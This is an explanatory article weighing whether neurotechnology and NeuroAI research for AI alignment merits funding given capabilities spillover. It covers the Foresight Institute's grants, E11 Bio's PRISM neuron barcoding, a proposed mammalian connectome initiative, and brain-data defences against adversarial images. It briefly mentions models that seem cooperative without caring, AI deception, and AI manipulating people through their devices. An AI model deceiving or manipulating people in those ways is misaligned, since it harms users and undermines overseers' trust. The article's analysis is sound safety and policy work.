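# Is neurotechnology research for AI alignment worth funding if it also speeds up AI?

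## What are these research programmes, and what is capabilities spillover?

Neurotechnology research for AI alignment is brain research that its supporters hope will make advanced AI safer. It includes better ways of recording from living brains, maps of how neurons connect, computer programs that imitate brains, and devices that might help people think more clearly. Usually, a team of neuroscientists asks for money from a foundation that has a limited budget for reducing the risks of AI. If the foundation agrees, it has less to give to people who study AI systems directly. It also takes an unusual risk, because what the team learns about brains could help companies sooner build the powerful AI that the foundation is worried about.

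The funding requests vary widely in size. *Cause Area* (Cvitkovic, 2022), an essay written to interest philanthropists in neurotechnology, listed forecasting studies at under $100,000 and focused research organizations at up to millions of dollars a year each. A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit team, run like a start-up, that builds one scientific tool or dataset as a public good.

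A neurotechnology is a tool that observes or alters the state of a nervous system. This definition, from Cvitkovic, includes antidepressants, but the proposals for AI safety mostly concern hardware and software: brain scanners, electrodes, and microscopes that image brain tissue finely enough to trace its wiring. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both.

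Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. These can differ, since a system that does what a malicious user intends is bad for everyone else. Cvitkovic also questions whether "human values" are well defined enough for a system to pursue, a doubt that applies to every proposal to read values out of brains.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive is of little use to a funder unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

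### How brain research might make AI safer

Developers already train AI systems on what people write, draw and say. Some researchers would like to record the underlying thoughts. Cvitkovic imagines a scanner that detects a person's moral judgments during ordinary life, without the person having to voice them, while smart glasses record the situation that prompted each one. The paired situations and judgments would become training data. Better imaging might also separate the judgment from the motivated reasoning that surrounds it. However, a system trained to raise a measured signal of wellbeing could raise the signal without improving wellbeing, or while making it worse. A crude example is what the field calls wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure circuits.

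Another hope is to use neurotechnology to improve people rather than the AI. Researchers might solve alignment faster if they had better concentration or memory, or were warned when they fell into a known bias. Cvitkovic adds that neurotechnology might help people keep agreements. With accurate lie detection, for example, companies that control the hardware needed for AGI could sell it only to customers who had verifiably committed not to build certain risky systems.

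Another programme studies how brains come to have values. Most people grow up caring about at least some other people, and if neuroscientists found the mechanism, engineers might build its counterpart into an AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes the brain's learning subsystem (chiefly cortex, striatum and cerebellum), which learns within a lifetime, from its largely innate steering subsystem (chiefly hypothalamus and brainstem), which supplies drives and reward signals. He looks for the mechanism in the steering subsystem. This work belongs to NeuroAI, research that uses neuroscience to build or understand AI, and AI to understand brains. Cvitkovic suggests that brain-like systems might also be easier to test, because researchers could ask a person and an AI the same hard moral question and compare the AI's computations with a detailed scan of the person's brain. The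 comparison would be of little use unless neuroscientists understood how the person's brain produced its answer.

The most ambitious proposal is to copy brains. A whole brain emulation (WBE) is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would over long periods. Building one would probably involve connectomics, the work of mapping the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. Such a map is called a connectome. Partial brain emulation (PBE) reproduces some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole person. A lo-fi emulation is a model trained on behaviour and limited brain data to imitate an animal or person without copying the brain in detail. Cvitkovic observes that a perfect emulation would share at least one human's values by definition. However, it would be only as trustworthy as that human. He also suggests that many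 rougher imitations, each predicting one person's moral judgments, could form a "moral parliament" to advise an advanced AI, since real people would answer too slowly.

### The workshop of January 2023

In January 2023, sixteen technical researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways neurotechnology might help with alignment, and sorted their ideas into six clusters. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the organisers' account, is still a convenient overview of the field.

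| Cluster | Route | An example from the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| BCIs to extract human knowledge | Reading brains | Collect a large body of brain recordings, label them with the values and traits that go with each brain state, and train a model on them |
| Neurotech to enhance humans generally | Enhancing thinkers | Connect AI researchers brain to brain, so that they share concepts and context directly |
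| Understanding how humans form values | Learning how values form | Investigate a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that innate brain structures contribute to moral reasoning; if it is correct, build such a structure into an AGI |
| Cyborgism | Enhancing thinkers, with some reading | Steer a model with recordings of people thinking about good things, as users now steer it with text |
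| Whole brain emulation | Emulating brains | Set a team of emulated people to work on alignment |
| BCIs to create a "reward signal" | Reading brains | Let an AI system test how people's brains respond to actions it might take, and learn from the responses |

Cyborgism is the use of technology such as AI to extend human abilities, for instance by interleaving a person's thinking with a model's. A reward signal is the score a system learns to maximise when its developers train it by trial and error. If a BCI supplied that score, human brains could keep giving feedback while the system learns, whereas a labelled set of recordings is finished before training starts.

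All of the six clusters except the study of how values form need measurements from living, behaving people, and the available instruments limit what can be measured. Functional MRI covers the whole brain at a resolution of about a millimetre and a second, orders of magnitude too coarse to show single neurons. Electrodes get much closer to individual cells, but inserting them destroys other cells, and the organisers judged that too many would be damaged for each one recorded to use electrodes at the scale of a whole brain. The organisers were more hopeful about ultrasound and optical methods.

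This is only a structured brainstorm. The organisers call their account preliminary and expect the list to be incomplete. Participants chose whether to rank the clusters by timeline, cost, feasibility or impact. Nobody chose cost, so the organisers quickly did that ranking themselves.

### Capabilities spillover

The organisers of the Foresight Institute's annual *Neurotechnology Workshop* hope that the field will give people tools to collaborate or compete with AI, or will offer insight into how to build more human-like AGI. The second possibility is also a worry, because anyone who learns how to build a human-like AGI has learned how to build an AGI.

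In AI research, "capabilities" means what a system can do, whether or not it does it safely. Capabilities spillover happens when research funded for safety unintentionally speeds up general AI progress. It can happen through at least four channels, and a project may be prone to spillover through one but not the others.

Critics most readily mention ideas for algorithms as a channel for spillover. Simple models of the neuron, in which a cell adds up its inputs and fires once they pass a threshold, partly inspired deep learning, the method behind current AI. Cvitkovic cites this history as a reason to think neuroscience could give AI researchers more powerful algorithms. Once an idea is published, others can also copy it with almost no effort.

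Datasets and tools can spill over even if nobody extracts a new principle from them. For example, a simulator written for circuits in the cortex will also run circuits that no brain contains. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (McCay, 2026), a post about a talk with Michael Bain and Avinash Singh, describes a chain of effects that the speakers call the "neural democratisation of AI". Better neurotechnology yields more brain data, neuroscientists use the data to build better brain models, and AI researchers draw on those models to make systems that need fewer examples and less energy. More companies and countries can then build frontier AI, which gives regulators more developers to watch. In this account, the harm comes as much from the number of developers as from how fast the leading ones advance. The links are conjectures, and the speakers leave open whether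 neurotechnology will fundamentally advance AI. They point to one early experiment, in which researchers improved the performance of a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) by using brain waves recorded from the scalp to adjust how much weight it gave to different parts of its input.

Trained people are a third channel for spillover. A grant for computational neuroscience pays for students who learn to build and analyse large networks, and some of them may go on to AI companies. This spillover should be greatest where the brain research is most computational. Cvitkovic notes that neurotechnology development relies mainly on neurobiology, biomedical engineering and medical devices, and so mostly does not compete with AI safety for staff. By the same reasoning, an expert in electrode coatings has little to offer an AI company.

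The last channel is proof that something can be done. A team could keep its code and data secret but still show every competitor that the approach is worth funding by demonstrating a working result. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on the order in which inventions arrive, Sandberg notes that many technologies are "sleeping beauties" that stay unused for years until someone makes the right investment. A public demonstration is a good way to prompt that investment. Keeping methods secret doesn't close this channel, and it may not close the others either. The workshop's organisers warn that secrecy makes development harder, and that it may be unattainable if investors expect access or if other groups are building the same thing.

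Brain research could do harm in other ways too. Cvitkovic lists addiction, governments that monitor or alter their citizens' values, and AI systems that manipulate people through the devices they use. These harms depend on somebody using the technology on people, whereas spillover could come from a wiring diagram of a dead mouse's brain.

Spillover is not limited to brain research. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks it plausible that some alignment and safety work has already sped up progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. To judge a brain project fairly, a funder should therefore compare its spillover with that of the safety work the same money would otherwise buy, rather than with zero.

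### Differential technology development

If nearly all useful research has mixed effects, a funder needs a way to choose among projects. The usual proposal is differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the idea as "differential technological development". Bostrom argued that when a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. But people can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors could be developed before biological weapons.

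Sandberg emphasizes relative timing. Even if people eventually build every important technology, the order in which they build them can affect how much harm results. He suggests that the New World would have escaped massive pandemics if someone had invented vaccines before the age of long sea voyages. He distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend against it, or replace it. Brain research could in principle supply all three kinds, since data on human values might make AI systems safer, enhanced people might cope with them better, and emulations might replace them. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, suggests that philanthropic research funders, as well as governments, could use the principle to set priorities.

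To illustrate, suppose that AGI is ten years away and a method for making it safe is twelve years away, so the method would come two years late. A grant that brings the method forward by three years and AGI by one would get the method there on time. If a grant instead brings the method forward by one year and AGI by three, the method comes four years late, even though the grant has advanced safety research. The workshop's organisers similarly suggest that an approach that adds more to capabilities than to alignment should perhaps not count as an alignment approach. This test is too lenient in one respect, because an approach can pass it and still bring AGI forward, which leaves every other safety programme with less time.

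The main difficulty is predicting what a discovery will be used for. In 2002, Bostrom placed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, because it could help with other dangers, and he wanted it before advanced nanotechnology. His main exception was that nanotechnology might deserve to come first if it mattered that superintelligence came from uploading (emulating human brains), because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective. Some well-informed people tell him that BCIs are obviously defensive, because they may help humans keep pace with AI, while others tell him that they are obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to control people.

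A finding about how the brain learns is even harder to classify than a device, because it has no particular use until somebody gives it one. Cvitkovic thinks that neuroscience might favour safer kinds of AI over dangerous ones, but does not see how anyone could be confident of that in advance. Waiting until the uses are clear does little to help, because of what Sandberg identifies as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people seldom notice a technology when they could do most to shape it. Nielsen sensibly recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators, but a funder that stops funding a line of research cannot withdraw findings that have already been published.

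A funder considering a particular grant therefore has to estimate how likely the research is to succeed and how much safer AI would be if it did. The funder also has to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of the grant, not counting discoveries that other laboratories would have made anyway. Finally, the funder has to consider whether the results would be ready in time to be used, which is a pressing concern because the workshop's participants expected the most valuable routes to be the slowest.

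## Who funds the work, and through what organisations?

*Cause Area* estimated in 2022 that neuroscience receives about $20 billion a year, of which about $4 billion goes to developing non-drug neurotechnologies. But Cvitkovic found almost nobody whose stated aim was to get the safer neurotechnologies first. Neurotechnology for AI safety depends largely on small private grant programmes, which give away thousands of times less.

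### The Foresight Institute's grants

The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco Bay Area non-profit founded in 1986, opened an AI safety grant programme in August 2023. It expected to give $1–1.2 million a year across three areas. One covered brain-computer interfaces, whole brain emulation and lo-fi emulation, and the others were computer security and how multiple AI systems behave together. The planned total rose to $1.5–2 million in 2024. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered $4.5–5.5 million a year across four areas. By 2026 the programme had a new name, and Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered about $3 million a year across seven areas, including longevity and nanotechnology.

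None of these calls gives a separate figure for neurotechnology. If Foresight had split the money evenly, neurotechnology would have received $330,000–400,000 a year under the 2023 plan, a little over $1 million under the 2025 plan, and about $430,000 in 2026. An even split is only a guess, and the 2026 figure may be too low, because Foresight gives larger grants in the areas closest to AI safety. The entire 2025 programme, including security, came to about an eighth of one per cent of the $4 billion in Cvitkovic's estimate.

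Foresight's actual spending also differed from its plans. In an early appeal for donations on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, the Foresight Institute reported that it had supported ten projects since the launch, at a total cost of $440,000. It had one recurring donation of about $1 million a year. Foresight thought another twelve applications deserved support but could not afford to fund them, and it often gave successful applicants only the smallest sum they had asked for. It also named two likely ways for the programme to fail. The projects could be poor, or they could succeed in areas that turned out not to matter for AI safety.

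The neurotechnology grants have mostly funded early-stage research. One gave seed money to a plan to measure how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so researchers might be able to control and record all of them and learn what an emulation of a larger brain would have to reproduce. Another grant supported silicon nanoparticles that should reduce the scattering of light in living brain tissue, which would let researchers image deeper into a mammal's brain. A third went to expansion X-ray microtomography, a proposed imaging method that might be fast enough to make mapping a human connectome feasible.

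The Foresight Institute counts all three as AI safety projects, but their safety benefits depend on a long series of later steps that the grants do not pay for. The same list contains a much more direct project, on "self-other overlap". Its researchers train AI models to represent themselves and others in similar ways, and hope this will make the models less deceptive. This work involves no brain recording, so a total for this category would overstate how much Foresight spends on neurotechnology.

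Foresight's reasons for funding this work have also changed. In 2023 it wanted software that would share human values because it was based on human brains. Its 2025 call referred to neurotechnology "to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI". A newer call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, has a deadline of 31 October 2026 and groups brain emulation with nanotechnology and life extension as work that "a good AI transition makes possible". This presents emulation as a benefit of AI going well, which is a different argument from saying that emulation will help AI go well. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which describes the call in detail, makes both arguments and still presents emulation as an alternative to misaligned AI. Reviewers will still ask how much each project reduces existential risks from AI, such as human extinction, and whether it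 can show results within one to three years. A donor who cares only about AI safety should probably judge grants individually rather than by category.

### Other AI safety funders

Staff at the Amaranth Foundation, a private philanthropy, co-wrote a roadmap for the field, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), and the foundation has also issued a request for information. A summary of the roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, concedes that neuroscience has so far moved too slowly to influence AI, and that copying some features of brains could increase the risk.

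Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne also co-wrote the roadmap. Marblestone co-founded an organisation that sets up neurotechnology projects, and Payne runs one of those projects and has had a grant from Foresight. Because these funders and grantees are closely connected, a donor should not count similar recommendations in a funder's roadmap and a grantee's proposal as two independent opinions.

Brain researchers can also apply to the larger AI safety funds, where they compete with people who study AI systems directly. The British government's AI Security Institute runs one called the Alignment Project, which received more than 800 applications in its first round and chose 60 projects, in fields that include cognitive science. EA Funds, which distributes donations from the effective altruism movement, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund, mainly for technical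 AI safety and AI governance. A neurotechnology team would presumably have to present its work as technical safety. In 2022, Cvitkovic entered a short version of his essay for a prize that Open Philanthropy, another large funder, offered for new causes. Such a prize rewards the argument for a cause but does not commit the funder to supporting it.

### How a focused research organization works

A $100,000 grant can pay for testing an idea, but not for building a machine that maps whole brains. That would take chemists, microscope engineers and programmers working on the same equipment for years. In a proposal published in August 2025 by IFP, a Washington think tank, Marblestone and Payne argue that neither universities nor companies are well placed to employ such a team.

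In a university laboratory, a young scientist needs publications to win a permanent post and the head must keep winning grants, so neither can easily direct dozens of engineers towards a single goal for five years. A company could hire the engineers, but a brain map is most useful to science if everyone can have it, and a company that gives its map away has little to sell. Drug companies might gain something from the map, but no single company would gain enough to justify paying for it.

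An FRO tries to avoid both problems. Funders give it enough money at the start to buy equipment and hire a full-time team, which works towards agreed milestones. Once it has delivered its product to users, the FRO gives up its original funding and may close and pass its equipment to a successor. Convergent Research, the non-profit that Marblestone co-founded, pioneered the model.

Marblestone and Payne call such an organisation "the only realistic path forward" for whole-brain mapping. They have an obvious interest in the claim, and it is too strong. Biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus and computer scientists at Google have together mapped the brain of a male fruit fly. Both teams said that neither could have done it without the other, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. A mouse's brain is thousands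 of times larger than a fly's, so the same partners might not be able to map one. But the collaboration shows that a leading AI developer is willing to put its own staff into connectomics, which matters for any estimate of what would happen without safety funding.

### E11 Bio and the cost of tracing neurons

E11 Bio is the FRO that matters most here. It started in 2021, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*, and is based in Alameda, California, where it works to make connectomes of whole mammalian brains affordable.

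To make a connectome, researchers usually cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to follow every neuron from one slice to the next. The images are grey and the neurons lie tightly together, so the software often splits one neuron in two or merges two into one. People must then find and correct these mistakes. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, cite a project that traced about 1,500 mouse neurons, which took years of human revision and over a million manual corrections. A lost or damaged slice makes tracing harder because it leaves a gap in every neuron that passes through it.

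Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, attributes more than 95% of the cost to this proofreading. He adapts estimates from Wellcome, a British medical charity, which put the cost of one mouse connectome by electron microscopy at $7 billion to $21 billion.

E11's answer, PRISM, is to give each neuron a label that software can read. The steps are as follows:

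1. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 distinguishable proteins. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, and the cell fills with whichever proteins they encode. Since each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible combinations, leaving out cells with none.
2. The team slices the tissue and embeds it in a gel that swells to five times its original length. An ordinary light microscope can then make out details as small as about 35 nanometres, enough to see synapses.
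3. Antibodies stain a few of the proteins at a time. After seven rounds of staining, photographing and washing, the team knows which combination each cell contains.
4. Software uses the combinations as barcodes. Neighbouring fibres with different barcodes must belong to different neurons. Fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if there is a gap between them.

The pilot study used a piece of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Software that used the barcodes traced neurons about eight times further before making an error than software that had only grey images. Payne and colleagues estimate that the brain contained about 100,000 different barcodes, and 80% of the cells they examined had a barcode that no other cell shared.

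This is good evidence that the labels help, but a funder can't use it to estimate the cost of mapping a whole brain. The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that the viruses had labelled. The sample was one hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse's brain is about 50,000 times larger. In a larger volume, more neurons will share a barcode by chance, so E11 aims to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume it images about tenfold each year. Payne predicts that PRISM, along with cheaper microscopes and more efficient software, will make a mouse connectome at least 100 times cheaper.

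### The proposal to map five brains

Marblestone and Payne would like a second FRO to use these methods at full scale. They propose that the US Congress fund a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, which would map the brains of five small mammals and publish the results.

When companies train AI models, they reward answers that people approve of. Marblestone and Payne suspect that this changes how a model behaves without changing its underlying drives, much as a sociopath can learn to seem cooperative without caring about anyone. In mammals, what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem sends out several, sometimes competing, reward signals that push animals towards bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, and the best existing maps cover pieces of cortex but not the steering subsystem. Marblestone and Payne argue that AI developers could use maps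 of this circuitry as a reference when designing reward systems.

The animals are a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Marblestone and Payne call these five species, but there are four, since both mice belong to the same one. They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives: prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Circuits that all the animals share might be basic to mammalian motivation, while those that differ might explain the differences in behaviour.

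With one vole, however, researchers could not easily tell whether an unusual circuit was common to voles or specific to that animal. According to Payne's own roadmap, understanding the variety of individual brains will take many connectomes. The five maps would be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about social behaviour than for testing them.

The planned work runs over five years:

| Year | What the initiative would produce |
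|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and a pilot image of about 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | A connectome of the male mouse, with cell types and major neurotransmitters marked |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer that any AI laboratory can query |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event at which alignment researchers search for circuits that steer behaviour |
| 5 | Final datasets, and a facility that outside users can hire at cost |

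The total is $150 million, with about $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs. That averages $30 million a brain, or $20 million without the equipment. Even the higher figure is less than 1/200 of the low end of the range that Payne adapted from Wellcome. In 2024 he predicted a 100-fold saving, which would bring the cost of a mouse connectome down to between $70 million and $210 million. He expected later brains to cost tens of millions or less, but only after somebody had paid to develop the method and buy the microscopes.

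Marblestone and Payne describe the technology as ready, but the pilot image they promise in the first year would be a thousand times larger than the sample E11 described in October 2025, and they promise a whole mouse brain a year after that. With $50 million of equipment, the team could work faster than E11 has, but the budget looks more like a target than an estimate of what the work will cost.

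Congress would have to raise the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, by $30 million a year for five years. It would also have to authorise the initiative as an FRO under the NSF's existing power to make agreements more flexible than ordinary grants. Marblestone and Payne think this would fill a gap in the BRAIN Initiative, the large American neuroscience programme that began in 2013. Congress gave the National Institutes of Health several years of money for its part of that programme but did not do the same for the NSF.

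For a private safety funder, $30 million a year is a lot, about six times the Foresight Institute's whole grant programme at its 2025 level, which the institute rounded to $5 million. It is modest for public neuroscience, at less than 1% of the $4 billion that Cvitkovic estimated. Philanthropists could plausibly pay to show that a tool works, and governments could pay to use it. The proposal also appeals to governments on other grounds, because the same maps could help drug developers with depression and eating disorders, and engineers with energy-efficient chips.

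IFP lists the initiative among projects that still "need people to build them". Meanwhile, E11 Bio published the details of PRISM on 1 October 2025 and announced the next day that its brain-mapping dataset was available through Amazon's open-data service.

### Who can use the results

Since FROs exist to produce public goods, they cannot easily restrict who benefits. E11 Bio comes close to a compromise by letting only academic and non-profit users order the DNA that encodes the barcodes, according to its *PRISM Technology*. But the images, reconstructed neurons and processing software come under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, use them if they give credit and share any adapted versions on the same terms. An AI company would have little use for the DNA and far more interest in the data, which it can already download.

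E11 wants such users. In his roadmap, Payne lists "powerful brain-inspired AI systems" among the first benefits of a mouse connectome, along with abilities such as continual learning, and mentions improved AI safety in the same sentence. He also invites partners who want to develop more human-like AI. Marblestone and Payne expect their initiative to train graduate students in brain-inspired AI engineering. They count these outcomes as benefits, though a safety funder may see them as spillover.

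There is still a good case for openness, because alignment researchers at universities and small charities could not use the maps if a company owned them, and scientists elsewhere can check public data for mistakes. Earlier in 2026 the Foresight Institute said that it preferred open-source projects unless there was a specific reason against it, but its call that closes in October requires grantees to release their code, data and other outputs. Under those terms, a grantee would have to publish a result even after discovering halfway through the project that it was more useful for building powerful AI than for making it safe. A funder worried about spillover would need to agree on an exception before the work begins, or choose projects whose results it would be happy for any AI company to have.

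## What could brain research contribute to AI safety, and how strong is the evidence?

The Amaranth Foundation's roadmap is the most detailed account of how brain research could make AI safer. Mineault and colleagues start from the premise that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they come with safeguards. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world without coming to much harm, understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. If these abilities depend on how brains are built and how they learn, engineers might be able to give AI systems the same features.

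The roadmap sorts the possible benefits into robustness, specification and assurance, following a framework the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means a system responds safely to unexpected inputs, including those an attacker has designed to fool it. Specification means the system does what people meant, even if they described it badly. Assurance means people can check what the system is doing. Some proposals aim to simulate a whole mind, in the hope of achieving all three at once.

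There were seven proposals in the version of November 2024, and a revision in April 2025 added an eighth, on evolution.

### The proposals and their obstacles

The most concrete proposal is to build "sensory digital twins", networks that predict how the neurons in an animal's visual or auditory system will respond to a picture or sound. To build a visual twin, researchers show an animal thousands of images, record its neurons, and train a network on the results. A shared core turns each image into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron weighs those features to predict how fast the neuron will fire. Nobody can inspect every connection in a living visual system, but researchers could inspect those in the core to learn how brains see so reliably, and then build the same methods into AI.

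Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies of mice and macaques to estimate how much recording this would take. The share of a neuron's predictable response that a twin captures, *F*, rises with recording time *t* roughly as

*F* = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and *a* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, a twin would reach 80% after about 3 hours of recording in the macaque's primary visual cortex (V1, the first part of the cortex to process images), 8 hours in the mouse's, and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area in the macaque. Those times are feasible or nearly so. However, most of the studies tested their twins on images much like the training images, which is the easiest test. In one mouse dataset, the core also improved far more slowly with extra data than the readouts did, and the core is the part that would matter for safety.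 The obstacle that the roadmap singles out is the need to measure how neurons respond to deceptive images as well as ordinary ones. The intended benefit is robustness, which has an obvious safety use, but any company that sells a vision system would want it too.

An "embodied digital twin" would imitate an entire animal. Researchers would train a network on brain activity and behaviour, then let it control a simulated body in a simulated world. In one early version, a network learned to make a virtual rat move like real rats, and its activity came to resemble activity in the real animals' motor circuits. The argument for safety is that only a small proportion of all possible intelligent systems would behave in ways that suit people, and that brain data might steer training towards those systems. Mineault and colleagues say that this premise needs careful examination. They also note that recordings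 cover only some of the neurons and few of the rare situations in which a safe agent most needs to behave well. Researchers could instead build biophysically detailed models from connectomes, which are wiring diagrams of the brain, and the properties of individual cells. But connectomes do not usually show how strong each connection is, or the rules by which connections change as the animal learns. If either kind of simulation worked for a human being, it would reproduce human intelligence along with the traits that make it safe.

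Other contributors to the roadmap, Eli Bingham and five co-authors, propose a more abstract model of the mind, a "cognitive architecture" that formally describes how a person represents a task, reasons about it and decides. They would train one model to predict what people do in many different tasks, a second to write a readable program that explains the behaviour, and a third to run such programs with limited computing power. Because the architecture would have separate parts, engineers could check each one on its own and be more confident in the system. The obstacles are the cost of collecting enough human data, the computing power required, and the need for a new programming language.

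Bingham and colleagues say they want systems "qualitatively safer and more capable" than today's, so they aim to improve general performance as well as safety. They would look for useful human assumptions in tasks where people do much better than AI. Their leading example was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids. Newer models have largely closed the gap on the original puzzles. Other tasks may still show a large gap, but ARC suggests that ordinary AI development can close such gaps before anyone has reverse-engineered the human advantage.

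The proposal added in 2025, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is to have AI systems acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals evolved them, from movement and simple sensing through competition and cooperation to tool use. Between generations, an algorithm would compress what the system had learned into a much smaller "genome". This imitates the human genome, which holds about a gigabyte but specifies a brain whose wiring might take 10¹⁵ bits to write out. Zador expects the compression to keep general lessons and discard strange errors, such as mistaking a cow for a camel because it is standing on sand.

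Zador illustrates the value of intermediate stages with a search through 20 two-way choices. There are 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million. Four known waypoints would split the search into five stages of four choices each, so there would be 5 × 2⁴ = 80 options to try. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that somebody already knows the waypoints. Finding them is most of the problem, and Zador lists designing and validating task sequences among the work still to be done. Existing compression methods would also have to handle much larger networks. He calls the hoped-for result "AI domestication", by analogy with dogs, which get on with people partly because the two species share social circuits. He also promises learning from less data, better generalisation and more autonomous behaviour, all of which would ordinarily count as capabilities.

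The proposal closest to alignment in the strict sense is to identify the brain's objectives. AI developers train a network using a loss function, a measure of error that training reduces. If researchers could infer the brain's loss functions, or the rewards that motivate people to care for others, developers could build the good ones into AI systems and leave out the drives for aggression and power. One method is to train networks on different tasks and see which network's internal activity best matches the brain's.

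A network's match to brain recordings is weak evidence about the brain's goal. Scores on a standard benchmark that compares vision networks with brains have been flat for six years. In one language experiment, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain activity in English speakers listening to podcasts, even though the listeners were presumably not translating German. Mineault and colleagues call this a lack of identifiability, meaning that many different goals fit the same recordings. Researchers trying to identify concern for others will face a harder version of this problem.

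Lastly, AI researchers can borrow neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside a network, a field called interpretability. For example, researchers found units in an image classifier that seemed to respond to curves. They tested the units with curves of many angles and degrees of bend, much as neuroscientists test cells in the visual cortex, and then built a circuit by hand that behaved the same way. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activity into many simpler features and resembles a technique neuroscientists already used. By strengthening one such feature, researchers produced a version of the Claude language model that kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge.

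Of these contributions, this one offers the clearest gain in assurance, and the methods already work on large commercial models. But it's an odd reason to fund neurotechnology, because it needs no new brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may have already taken most of the useful ideas, and that many neuroscience methods were designed for noisy, partial data. Someone studying an artificial network can read every connection exactly.

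### Safety or general performance

Mineault and colleagues admit that NeuroAI has mostly pursued capabilities. They say they preferred approaches that would improve safety without drastically increasing capability, but they do not estimate the capability gain for any of the proposals. Making a system more robust can improve both. For example, a self-driving car that copes with a snowstorm it has never seen is both safer and more capable.

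Other researchers in the field are more interested in making AI more capable than in making it safe. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), an overview of the field, presents NeuroAI as the most likely source of AI's next big ideas. Its discussion of safety covers hazards that the new systems would bring, such as manipulation by machines that model human emotions, and the difficulty of certifying a machine that keeps learning after its release. So a safety funder cannot assume that researchers who answer a call for NeuroAI proposals will share the funder's priorities.

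A safety funder can still pay for work that a company would also like, because a method that prevents accidents is worth having even if it sells products. But companies have their own reasons to pay for general performance, so the funder's money makes less difference there, and better performance may bring powerful AI sooner. Mineault and colleagues add that the research would help people with neurological disease even if it did less for AI safety than they hope, which is a good reason for a health charity to support it.

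### Training vision networks to match animal brains

Researchers have fairly thoroughly tested one part of the programme, the use of brain recordings to make image classifiers harder to fool. An adversarial image is one altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. In Mineault's article in The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain*, a network correctly identifies a photograph of his dog Marvin as a chihuahua, but confidently classifies him as a microwave after Mineault adds a little targeted noise.

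Since such noise doesn't fool people, it seemed plausible that a network whose internal activity resembled a brain's would also resist it. In most of these studies, researchers trained a network to reduce two errors together:

total error = classification error + λ × mismatch with the brain.

The constant λ sets how much the match with the brain counts. To measure the mismatch, researchers might check whether two images that produce similar activity in the animal also produce similar activity in the network. The network sees only ordinary images during training, and the researchers then test it on altered ones. Mineault and colleagues collected the main results, all of which date from before 2025:

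| Recordings | How researchers used them | Test | Gain in accuracy over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1; 5,100 images | Matched the similarities between images | Random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| 188 neurons in the macaque's inferotemporal cortex, which helps recognise objects; 2,880 images | Matched the similarities between images | Adversarial images | 9.6% to 20.9% |
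| 102 neurons in macaque V1; 450 textures and noise patterns | Built a first stage for the network that behaves like V1 | Strong adversarial attacks | 18.1% to 37.1% |
| 458 neurons in macaque V1; 24,075 images | Trained the network to predict the neurons' responses as a second task | Distorted images | 9.0% |

The gains are surprisingly large for such small amounts of data. They do not show which animal or brain area is best, because the networks, images and attacks all differed. Two of the four rows do not involve an adversary, although noise and distortion also matter for safety.

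A more serious weakness is that most of these studies compared their networks with undefended ones. Engineers already have a good defence, adversarial training, in which they attack the network while it is learning and teach it the right answers. A funder needs to know whether using brain data works better than that method, or at least adds to it.

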